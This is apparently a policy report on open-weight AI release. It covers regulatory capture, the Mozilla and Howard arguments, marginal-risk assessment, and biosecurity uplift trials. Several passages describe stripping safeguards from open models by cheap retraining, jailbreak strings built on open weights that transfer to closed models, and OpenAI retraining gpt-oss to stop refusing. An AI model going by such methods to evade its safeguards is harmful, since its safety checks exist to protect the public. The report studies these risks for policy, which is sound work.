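The AI industry's spending on American elections also shows that it has no single position on regulation. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposed strict state rules on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that favored more regulation.

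The right remedy depends on which kind of capture is the problem. Exemptions and subsidies help if rules keep small companies out, but not if rules are too weak for large ones. Wei and colleagues recommend some measures that would help with both, such as more technical staff in government, independent funding for research and better access for civil society groups. One of their interviewees thought access mattered most before anyone had drafted a law, because the first draft largely determines the final law.

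## The Mozilla statement and the case for open release

Besides licensing, open-source advocates worried about several practices in the 2023 lists that assume a developer still controls its model after release. No developer has that control once the weights are public. If those practices became law, publishing a powerful model could effectively become illegal, even without an explicit ban. The two best-known statements of the open-source case are Jeremy Howard's essay of July 2023 and the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla published at the end of October, in the week of the Bletchley summit.

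### The statement and its signatories

The signatories of Mozilla's joint statement thought it naive, and possibly dangerous, to believe that society will be safe only if companies keep the most important models closed. They argued that openness lets independent researchers study what models can do and how they fail, helps regulators monitor large systems, and makes it easier for new companies to enter the market. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. The one-page statement does not mention any company, law or list of practices.

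None of the main 2023 lists claimed that closed control was the only path to safety. Two signatories of the Mozilla statement made its target clearer a week later in a Mozilla blog post, *A Third Way on AI* (2023). They objected to talk of licensing at the summit and to people who used the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI.

The statement has 1,821 signatures. Signatories with a business interest in open models included Yann LeCun of Meta, Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face, Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French company that publishes model weights. The digital ministers of France and Taiwan also signed, as did the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. So did several people known for work on the present harms of AI: Alondra Nelson, Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic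 Justice League, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute.

Such a varied group could agree partly because the statement commits its signatories to little. They acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models, that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, and that they themselves disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI. Someone who wanted to keep a particularly dangerous model closed could have signed without contradiction.

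The signatories answered the worry about abuse by pointing out that people abuse proprietary technology too, which is true but doesn't show that open and proprietary technology are equally risky. The blog post went further, claiming that internet history showed proprietary technologies to be "just as likely to be abused", but it gave no figures. Neither the statement nor the blog post estimated the marginal risk of open release.

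### Howard's distinction between use and development

Howard's essay argues the case more fully. It compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can guarantee will never cause harm. Howard concluded that the only way to prevent misuse of such a model is to deny people direct access and offer them a restricted service, such as a chatbot. But the few people with full access can retrain the model, study its internal workings and use it to build better ones. If AI became extremely powerful, others who wanted power would try to get the same access by spending about $100 million on their own model or by theft, bribery or blackmail. Large companies, governments and criminals would eventually have the technology, and the public would have no comparable means of defending itself.

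Howard's argument depends on AI becoming very powerful. If progress stalled, he wrote, strict rules would be unnecessary and might lead to some regulatory capture, but society could tolerate that. He took the possibility of catastrophe seriously, rather than arguing that it was speculative, and concluded that concentrated control would make the risk worse.

Howard wanted to regulate the use of models instead of their development. Suppose a company builds a product on an open model to advise doctors on drug doses. Under rules on use, the company would have to show the product was safe and would be liable if it harmed patients. The model's developer would normally be liable only if it had been negligent. Under rules on development, the developer would have to satisfy a regulator before anyone could build a product on the model. Howard also wanted companies to disclose when they connected AI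 to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks before some connections. He thought that if a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, securing the printers would be easier than restricting the world's computers.

Rules on use suit many of the harms that AI ethics researchers study, because an employer or a welfare agency can be identified and taken to court. They are much less useful against an anonymous group that downloads a model to plan an attack. Howard answered that defenders would have the same models and that society could protect the most dangerous equipment. That might work for software, where a defender can fix a flaw within days, but it is less reassuring for a pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

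Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model has to be used before it can hurt anyone. The OpenAI incidents of 2026 make development harder to separate from use, because both incidents began in the company's own testing or training work. Howard had already improved the distinction in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), which replaced "use" and "development" with "deployment" and "release". Deployment means running a system that uses a model, which a company can do internally, and release means giving the weights and code to somebody else. By these definitions, OpenAI had deployed its agents before the break-ins, so a rule on deployment could have covered them.

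The new terms also clarify the dispute, since a government could restrict the publication of weights without restricting training. Howard opposed restricting publication too. Willison (2024) quotes him arguing that if developers were legally liable for whatever people did with general-purpose tools, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make them.

### Which practices an open developer can follow

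The UK Government's guidance of October 2023 describes in detail how to prevent misuse. The Government wrote that part for models that customers reach through a company's servers, and acknowledged that developers who publish weights could not use many of the methods. It also noted the "significant benefits of 'open-source' AI systems for researchers, including for advancing AI safety". The guidance was therefore not an attempt to stop open release, but a law that copied its practices without exceptions could have had that effect.

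The next table covers the practices that matter most for open models. Many of the substitutes come from *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a later review of available methods by the UK AI Security Institute.

| Practice | Can a developer do this once the weights are public? | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor how people use the model | No, for copies that others run | Follow reports of misuse and trace modified copies |
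| Filter requests and answers | Only until a user removes the filter | Supply filters for users who want them |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Only until a user retrains it | Remove dangerous material from the training data |
| Check customers and ban suspicious ones | No | Vet the first recipients; enforce the licence |
| Withdraw the model or return to an older version | No | Stop downloads and publish a safer replacement |
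| Mark AI-generated material | Only until a user removes the mark | Include a watermark anyway, to help researchers track what spreads |
| Protect the weights from theft | No longer relevant | Protect them until release |
| Start with small or reversible releases | No; this has to come first | Offer the model as a hosted service before publishing it |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Yes, but too late to prevent release | Test before release, including versions retrained to be harmful |

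A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, so it can notice when someone repeatedly asks for fraudulent emails and investigate. If the fraudster runs a copy on their own computer, the developer can't see those requests and will probably learn about the fraud from the police, a researcher or a journalist, after the harm has happened. Tracing methods, such as a hidden mark in the weights, can help identify which model someone used, but a skilled user can get around them.

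A filter is usually a separate program that checks what goes into and out of a model. Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images, came with a filter that users could remove by deleting a single line of code, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Filters are still useful for a school or small business that wants a safe product, and they stop some people who lack the skill to remove them.

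Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that users could undo even techniques designed to resist tampering within minutes, using a few dozen training examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better, because the model then has little harmful knowledge to recover. In joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the Institute found that this was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added later, and did not noticeably reduce the model's general performance. However, filtering so much data is expensive, and some harmful documents get through. EleutherAI's involvement is significant because it is an open-source group, with two staff among the first signatories of the Mozilla statement, and it helped to develop one of the best safeguards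 for open models.

Developers can run customer checks, asking who wants the weights before sending them out. Meta tried this in early 2023 with its first LLaMA model, approving researchers case by case, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. These checks fail if one approved person shares the file. The UK guidance suggests that open developers try to enforce their licences. Enforcement might deter a company with a reputation and assets, but probably not an anonymous criminal.

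A developer that discovers a serious flaw in a released model can take down its download page, although copies will remain elsewhere. This still slows the model's spread. A better replacement may persuade ordinary users to switch, but people who want to exploit the flaw have reason to keep the old version.

Open developers are at much less of a disadvantage in testing. They can give auditors the full model, and the auditors can retrain it to see how dangerous it could become. The UK guidance also notes that open models offer more opportunities for independent evaluation, since many outsiders can examine them. Most of that scrutiny comes after release, though, when a bad result can no longer stop the model from spreading.

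Open developers can therefore follow most of the advice on training data, testing and reporting, but very little of the advice on controlling a model in use. A list designed with them in mind would recommend more work before release and would not penalise them for lacking logs or customer accounts. It would not solve the problem for a model whose safety depends on monitoring, because no substitute in the table restores the developer's control over a model in use.

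### The case for caution

In September 2023, Seger and colleagues published the most thorough argument against releasing some models openly. Twelve of the paper's 22 authors listed a GovAI affiliation, including six who had worked on GovAI's survey or on "Frontier AI Regulation". Another author worked at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who later signed the Mozilla statement, gave feedback on the paper.

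Critics of open release make two main arguments. The first is that a developer can't correct a mistake by withdrawing the model, because release can't be undone. The second is that users can remove safeguards or add dangerous abilities by retraining, so a test of the original model may not reveal what people will eventually be able to do with it. A closed model can also behave unexpectedly, but its developer can respond by changing it or shutting it down.

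Seger and colleagues also challenged the comparison with open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in an ordinary program, a programmer can often fix the faulty lines, and users can install the new version. Howard relied on this experience when he cited the principle that hiding how a system works is a poor way to keep it secure. Mozilla's blog post mentioned critical bugs that open source had helped to find in AI development tools, but those tools are conventional software. A harmful ability in a language model is spread across billions of numbers, and researchers may not know how to remove it without damaging something else, in which case finding it helps attackers much more than defenders.

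Publishing one model's weights can also make other models less secure. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An advocate of openness could reply that the companies learned about a weakness they would otherwise have missed. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how quickly the companies can fix the weakness.

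Cost is a weaker obstacle to misuse than it may seem. Meta reported using 1,720,320 chip-hours to train the largest Llama 2 model. At $1 to $2 an hour, Seger and colleagues put the cost at

1,720,320 × $1 ≈ $1.7 million to 1,720,320 × $2 ≈ $3.4 million

Running the finished model takes two chips, which anyone could rent for about $4 an hour together. A group without nearly enough money to train such a model could therefore easily afford to use one, which is also much of why the model is valuable to universities and small companies.

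Seger and colleagues thought that open source had brought large net benefits so far, and that the models of 2023 arguably had not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. They expected that *some* future models would be too dangerous to publish until society's defences improved, though these might become safe to publish later. In the meantime, developers could release models in stages, give researchers and auditors special access, and let the public have more say in decisions about AI.

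A practical weakness of these alternatives is that a company can refuse or withdraw special access. The Ada Lovelace Institute later found that outside testers often struggled to get it. The LLaMA leak also supports Howard's warning about theft, because it shows that unpublished weights don't always stay private.

### Who has to prove what

Much of the disagreement is about what should happen when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that it might be prudent to avoid open release of potentially dangerous capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". The GovAI survey's statement on open-sourcing similarly put the burden of proof on the developer. Howard objected that no open model could meet this standard, because someone could later retrain it for another purpose, even if its developer had used the same data and training methods as an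 approved closed model.

Others put the burden of justifying restrictions on governments. Computing's *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess* reports that Rishi Sunak promised "a very high bar for any restrictions on open source". The NTIA followed the same principle when it decided not to recommend restrictions without better evidence of marginal risk. In March 2024, Mozilla planned to challenge arguments for restricting access that relied on "unknown unknown" security risks. Officials who accepted such arguments could restrict any model, because nobody can disprove an unspecified risk.

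A simple calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that publishing a model now, and not a year from now, would bring $100 million in benefits. Suppose also that immediate release might enable an attack causing $50 billion in damage, which a year of further testing would prevent. Waiting is better on average if the probability of the attack is higher than

$100 million / $50 billion = 0.2%

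An expert who puts the risk at 0.1% would publish, while one who puts it at 1% would wait. The tests available in 2023 were far too crude to show which estimate was right. The decision therefore depends on which side has the burden of proof, because that determines what officials should assume until they have better evidence.

Irreversibility favours caution, because a developer can't recall a model after publishing it but can still publish one it has held back. Howard thought irreversibility also counted against regulation, because a licensing board and a few dominant companies might become too powerful for any later government to break up. He compared this to the medical principle of doing no harm and argued that there was time to learn more, citing an estimate that transformative human-level AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Rapid progress since then has made that estimate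 a poor basis for waiting. His worry about concentrated power holds up better, but legislators can repeal a temporary restriction on one model much more easily than anyone can collect every copy of that model once it is published.

Placing the whole burden of proof on either developers or regulators works poorly. No one can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every possible use, so a strict burden on developers amounts to a ban. A strict burden on regulators would make releases hard to block, because the developer usually has the only copy of an unreleased model and the regulator can't test it without help. A more workable rule would require developers to produce evidence, including the results of tests on retrained versions, and require the regulator to show from that evidence why release should wait. Seger and colleagues' call for rigorous risk assessments fits the requirement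 on developers. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes another compromise, in which tiers of open release depend on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk". A tiered system could exempt small models and still require strong evidence for the most capable ones.

### Ethics researchers who doubt openness

Several AI ethics researchers signed the Mozilla statement, but others doubted that open models would do much to spread power. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argued that companies used "open" in confusing ways, often as an aspiration or a marketing term. A later version appeared in *Nature* as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. Its criticism applies both to claims that open AI is good for democracy and to claims that it is bad for safety.

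Widder and colleagues looked at everything needed to build an AI system, including data, labour, development software and computing power. Publishing the weights shares only the finished model. A start-up can adapt that model, but it still has to rent computers, often from one of the largest technology companies, and it can't afford to train the next version itself. Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train a frontier model in 2023 cost between $10 million and $100 million, and cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion in the following years. If Meta stopped publishing its models, a start-up that relied on them would have to find another supplier.

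Openness can also benefit the company that publishes a model. Outside developers improve the model or build tools for it, and the company can use their work in its own products. Seger and colleagues made this point too, so the case for caution and the ethics critique overlap here. Widder and colleagues accepted that openness allows some outside oversight and lets people reuse and extend existing systems, and they did not conclude that companies should keep their models closed. But they argued that openness does not by itself change who controls the industry.

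Mozilla largely accepted this in its blog post. It linked to *Open (For Business)* and conceded that people could use open source to consolidate power if it was "not done right". It also wanted governments to enforce competition law. Amba Kak signed the joint statement about ten weeks after Sarah West, her colleague at the AI Now Institute, published the critique with Widder and Whittaker. One can consistently think that open models are useful for scrutiny and that they won't break up concentrated markets, though the statement's signatories emphasized the first point much more.

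Labour conditions are another reason for doubt. When Meta and IBM led an alliance to promote open AI, Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* contrasted the companies' moral claims with their treatment of workers. Content moderators in Kenya had sued over pay and conditions in their work for Meta. Releasing a model's weights does not reveal how much the developer paid the people who labelled its data.

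Events in July 2026 strengthened the warning about corporate interests. On 24 July, Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter to US lawmakers supporting open models, and about two dozen companies and groups signed it, including Meta and IBM, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that they asked policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on open-weight models. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Deana's newsletter, *are you there god*, lists Mozilla and Hugging Face among the signatories and notes that Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

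Nvidia sells chips for training and running both open and closed models, so it gains from almost any growth in AI. Microsoft's president had publicly supported licensing in May 2023, and OpenAI mainly sells access to closed models. Their signatures make it difficult to describe open release simply as a challenge to the largest companies, though they don't refute the arguments for openness. The signatures also count against the theory that every company with closed models wants to outlaw open ones.

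Abuse through image generators divides the critics more sharply, because it is a present harm that open release can make easier. Seger and colleagues list child sexual abuse material among the existing misuses of general-purpose models. Someone who removes the filter from an open image model can produce such material on their own computer, where no company can see the requests or cut off access. The victims may include real children whose photographs the user has altered. People who work to prevent this abuse can therefore favour limits on open release even if they do not expect a future catastrophe.

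Openness has also helped expose the problem. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse through links in LAION-5B, a public data set that developers had used to train versions of Stable Diffusion. They could check it because it was public, whereas outsiders can't inspect the data behind most closed image models. However, a developer could publish a data set for inspection without publishing a model that can generate new abuse images.

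The 2023 proposals on frontier models would have done little about image abuse. Training Stable Diffusion took far less computing than the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Anderljung and colleagues suggested as a threshold, and its misuse did not fit their focus on severe risks to public safety. A rule for image abuse would need to cover much smaller models, including many that open-source developers regard as harmless. It could require developers to remove abusive images from training data and test whether a model can produce such material before they publish it. Open developers can do both, and neither step depends on monitoring users after release.

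## Biosecurity tests of open models and the question of added risk

In late 2023, researchers from MIT and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists to test how much an open-weight language model would help them. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would enable more people to acquire pandemic agents, however strong the models' original safeguards. Critics replied that the participants might have done just as well with a search engine. The risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines is its marginal risk, which the signatories of the Mozilla statement had not tried to estimate.

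### One model with and without its safeguards

The participants ranged from people with no background in biology to graduate students in synthetic biology. They spent one to three hours trying to work out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus by making openly malicious requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The team chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to it, so it would probably not spread. The "Base" version kept Meta's safeguards. Outside developers had retrained the "Spicy" version to ignore those safeguards, and the research team trained it further on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference.

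The Base model almost always refused requests, while the Spicy model nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered all the information they would have needed, though one came very close. The researchers then tested the Spicy model and found that it could supply each missing piece if asked the right question. It also invented citations, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, compared with millions to train the original model.

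The study is good evidence that people can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards, but much weaker evidence that the model made anyone more dangerous. Every participant could use both versions and search the web, so there was no group using the internet alone to show whether people could have made the same progress without the Spicy model.

Gopal and colleagues had expected this objection. They argued that a model makes the information quicker to find and easier to understand, even if it is available elsewhere, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. That is plausible, but testing it would have required a comparison group. They also wrote that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point where open release did more harm than good, so their warning about later models was a forecast. They wanted developers who published weights, or failed to protect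 them, to be liable for any catastrophe that followed and to carry insurance against it.

### Six steps for assessing added risk

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for assessing claims of this kind. The 25 authors included Alondra Nelson and Seth Lazar, who had argued for a sociotechnical approach, as well as people from EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta. Their version of marginal risk covers only deliberate misuse, and it compares open models with closed ones as well as with existing tools such as web search. An assessment has six steps:

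1. The threat: say what the misuse is, who would attempt it and what resources they have. An untrained person working alone is a different threat from a state laboratory.
2. The existing risk: establish how likely the harm already is without open models.
3. The existing defences: find out what already prevents the harm and how well it works. In biology, this includes controls on who can buy materials and equipment.
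4. The evidence of added risk: compare what people can do with an open model and what they can do without one.
5. The ease of new defences: ask whether society could adapt, and whether open models would help the defenders too.
6. The assumptions: state what the conclusion takes for granted, for example about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Gopal and colleagues had described the threat clearly and covered existing defences in part, but had not completed any of the other four steps. Only the study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material completed all six steps. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete assessment was not necessarily flawed, but that it could not by itself show that open models had increased the risk.

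The framework can also count against open release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep access to the best tools. But they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already caused that harm and the defences looked weak.

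They acknowledged that the framework doesn't weigh the risks of release against the benefits, and doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. An official could therefore complete all six steps without knowing whether to allow a release. A blank at the fourth step means only that nobody has measured the risk, but it is easy to misread as evidence that the risk is small.

### A comparison with invented numbers

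Suppose researchers recruit 300 people without laboratory training, divide them into three groups of 100, and give them a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one. The figures in this table are invented.

| Tools | Successes out of 100 | Ratio to internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 5 | 1.0 |
| Internet and a closed model with its safeguards on | 6 | 1.2 |
| Internet and an open model with its safeguards removed | 9 | 1.8 |

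The last column uses a measure that Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose for all such experiments:

uplift = performance with AI / performance without AI

The open model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. Four more people succeed with it than with the internet, but only three more than with the closed model. If a slightly older open model already lets eight people succeed, publishing the new one adds just one more. Gopal and colleagues had no equivalent of the first row, so they couldn't calculate any difference from the internet baseline.

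New defences also change the result. Suppose the task were a real attack, and better screening by companies that make DNA to order stopped two-thirds of the successes in every group. Successes per 100 attempts would fall from nine to three with the open model, and from five to about 1.7 with the internet alone. Everyone would be safer than before the screening, but the open model would still add about 1.3 successes per 100 attempts.

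With groups of this size, the difference between five successes and nine could easily be due to chance. It has also been hard to tell an effect from chance in real experiments, because few beginners succeed at hard laboratory work whatever tools they have.

### From written plans to laboratory work

In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study comparing people who used a language model and the internet with people who used only the internet. Neither found that a language model significantly improved access to the information needed for a biological attack. These results supported the critics of the 2023 study, but they are now mostly of historical interest. The models were far weaker than current ones, and the participants produced plans and written answers without doing any laboratory work. Some of RAND's participants also lost time to refusals, which a person with a modified open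 model would not face.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Two later studies tested whether beginners could use that knowledge.

The first study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. The problems came from eight test sets, and novices had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had taken four of the test sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

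Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards. The models included leading closed ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If their safeguards rarely hindered users, an open model without any would add less risk than people tend to assume. But the participants were working on test questions, and someone who openly asked for help with a weapon would probably have met more refusals.

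The laboratory trial gave a much less alarming result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from three companies. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices attempted five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. The researchers provided safety training but no scientific guidance, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

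The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight disadvantage and a substantial benefit. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and they had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

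Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Much of the work depends on handling equipment and recognising healthy cells by eye, which a video may teach better than text. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents forecast a success rate of 27% for novices with AI and 12% for those without. Both groups did much worse, and their low success rates made any effect of AI harder to detect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting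 the difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, for example a fivefold increase, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The pooled estimate makes an increase of that size unlikely for a typical task with the models of mid-2025, but the trial can't rule out a smaller one that would still be worrying. The trial also left out setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

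Neither study compared open models with closed ones, so neither measured how much risk open release adds. The laboratory trial comes closer to doing so than it might seem, because it ran the companies' models without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. In that respect, they resembled an open model whose user has removed the safeguards.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

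In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Before release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero, and then trained it to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This addressed the objection that testing only the original model misses what retraining can add.

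The modified model scored below OpenAI's closed o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests. It generally beat the other open models, but often by a small margin. SecureBio, which had taken part in the 2023 study, ran four further tests, on which the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five percentage points better than DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what was already possible.

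This conclusion depends partly on the researchers' use of a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker might get out of a closed model. Ordinary users of o3 had to get past its safeguards, and OpenAI could close their accounts, so the real difference between the open and closed models was probably larger than the difference in their scores.

The comparison with other open models has the opposite problem. The team did not give those models the same harmful training, and acknowledged that it was therefore underestimating them. This strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little risk, but it also means that open models may already have been more dangerous than the results show.

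OpenAI also had an interest in the answer. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and decided that the modified model had not reached the company's "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. Still, the paper covers most of the six steps in some form, and the company published enough detail for outsiders to criticise it. The tests measured only the model's answers, without having people try to use them, so they can't show how many more novices would succeed.

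### Stronger safeguards at the leading companies

Evidence on open models was still thin when two companies decided that some of their closed models needed stronger protection. In May 2025, Anthropic applied a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did so partly because its own trials had shown notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

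Both companies described these decisions as precautions and said they had no definitive proof that the models had crossed the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues also criticise company trials for small samples and missing control groups. But extra safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate customers, so the decisions are some evidence that the companies took the danger seriously.

Experts may gain more than novices, since they can spot a model's mistakes and already know how to work in a laboratory. In 2026, Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates on planning exercises. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. If that result holds up, trials with novices could leave out the people a model would help first.

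These decisions make open release harder to justify, because no equivalent of the new safeguards would last on an open model with the same abilities.

### Whether the early answer still holds

As of 2024, nobody had shown how much open models added to biological risk, which was easily mistaken for the stronger claim that a language model offers little more than a search engine. Novices with AI can now answer questions that once required an expert, so the stronger claim is wrong for work on a computer. For practical laboratory work by novices, the best evidence suggests a modest benefit at most, but it comes from models that are now well over a year old.

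The narrower answer about open release still mostly holds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. A trial in which separate groups used the internet, a safeguarded closed model and a modified open model would answer the question much more directly.

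### How far open models trail closed ones

Until someone runs such a trial, the gap in general ability between open and closed models gives a rough indication. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI for an average gap of about four months. At the start of the year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had put the gap at less than a year.

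Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are a little longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months. Hedlin (2026) uses that estimate in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* to argue that the United States should develop safer open models of its own.

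None of these figures measures biological ability. The closest comparison is from August 2025, when gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A model's general scores also may not reflect its biological ability if the developer removed dangerous material from the training data.

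Participants in the laboratory trial used the best closed models of summer 2025. Because open models trail closed ones by three to seven months, by late 2026 anyone could download an open model that was probably at least as capable overall. The modest benefit that Hong and colleagues measured may therefore be closer to a minimum for the benefit from today's open models than to an estimate of it.

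The gap also limits how long a company can delay access to a dangerous ability by restricting it in a closed model, since open models may offer something similar within months. As with licensing, the delay helps only if others use it to improve their defences.

### Small additions and a rising baseline

The most serious objection to the marginal-risk framework is that small increases add up, a point the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes about successive releases. Each developer can truthfully report that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the open models already available, but once released, that model becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

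Another invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed at a task with existing tools, and that each new open model raises the success rate by a tenth of its previous value. After ten releases, the rate is

5% × 1.1<sup>10</sup> ≈ 13%

None of the ten releases raised novices' chance of success by more than about 1.2 percentage points, yet novices are now 2.6 times as likely to succeed. A regulator that approved every model adding less than two points would have approved all ten.

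OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by citing other open models with similar scores. The reasoning was sound for that decision, because withholding a model does almost nothing to reduce risk when similar ones are already available. It works less well as a rule for the whole industry, because if every developer follows it, small additions can add up to a large increase in risk that no one decided to accept.

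The framework from Kapoor and colleagues allows comparisons with several baselines, including hypothetical ones. Researchers could therefore report a new model's effect relative to both the latest open model and the internet without any AI. The second comparison would show the accumulated change, but it would become harder to run over time because search engines now include AI answers, which researchers would have to block, as Hong and colleagues did.

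The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes stricter scrutiny for open models that come closer to the abilities of the best closed models, with the most intensive testing for any that exceed them. This would focus effort on the releases most likely to add new risk. But closed models also improve, so an open model that stayed six months behind them would keep getting lighter scrutiny while its abilities grew. Fixed limits on particular abilities would avoid this, though someone would have to decide where to set them.

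### What the United States did with the evidence

In its July 2024 report, the NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk. It advised against immediate restrictions and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the models and be ready to act on it. This was a reasonable response to the lack of evidence of marginal risk, provided that the government did the monitoring.

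The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was much more favourable to open models. It encouraged American companies to develop them, citing their value to start-ups, researchers and US influence abroad, but let developers decide whether to publish weights. It dealt with biological risk mainly through other measures, including tests of frontier models and a requirement that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Screening works the same way whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. The plan therefore put more weight on the fifth step of the framework than on the fourth.

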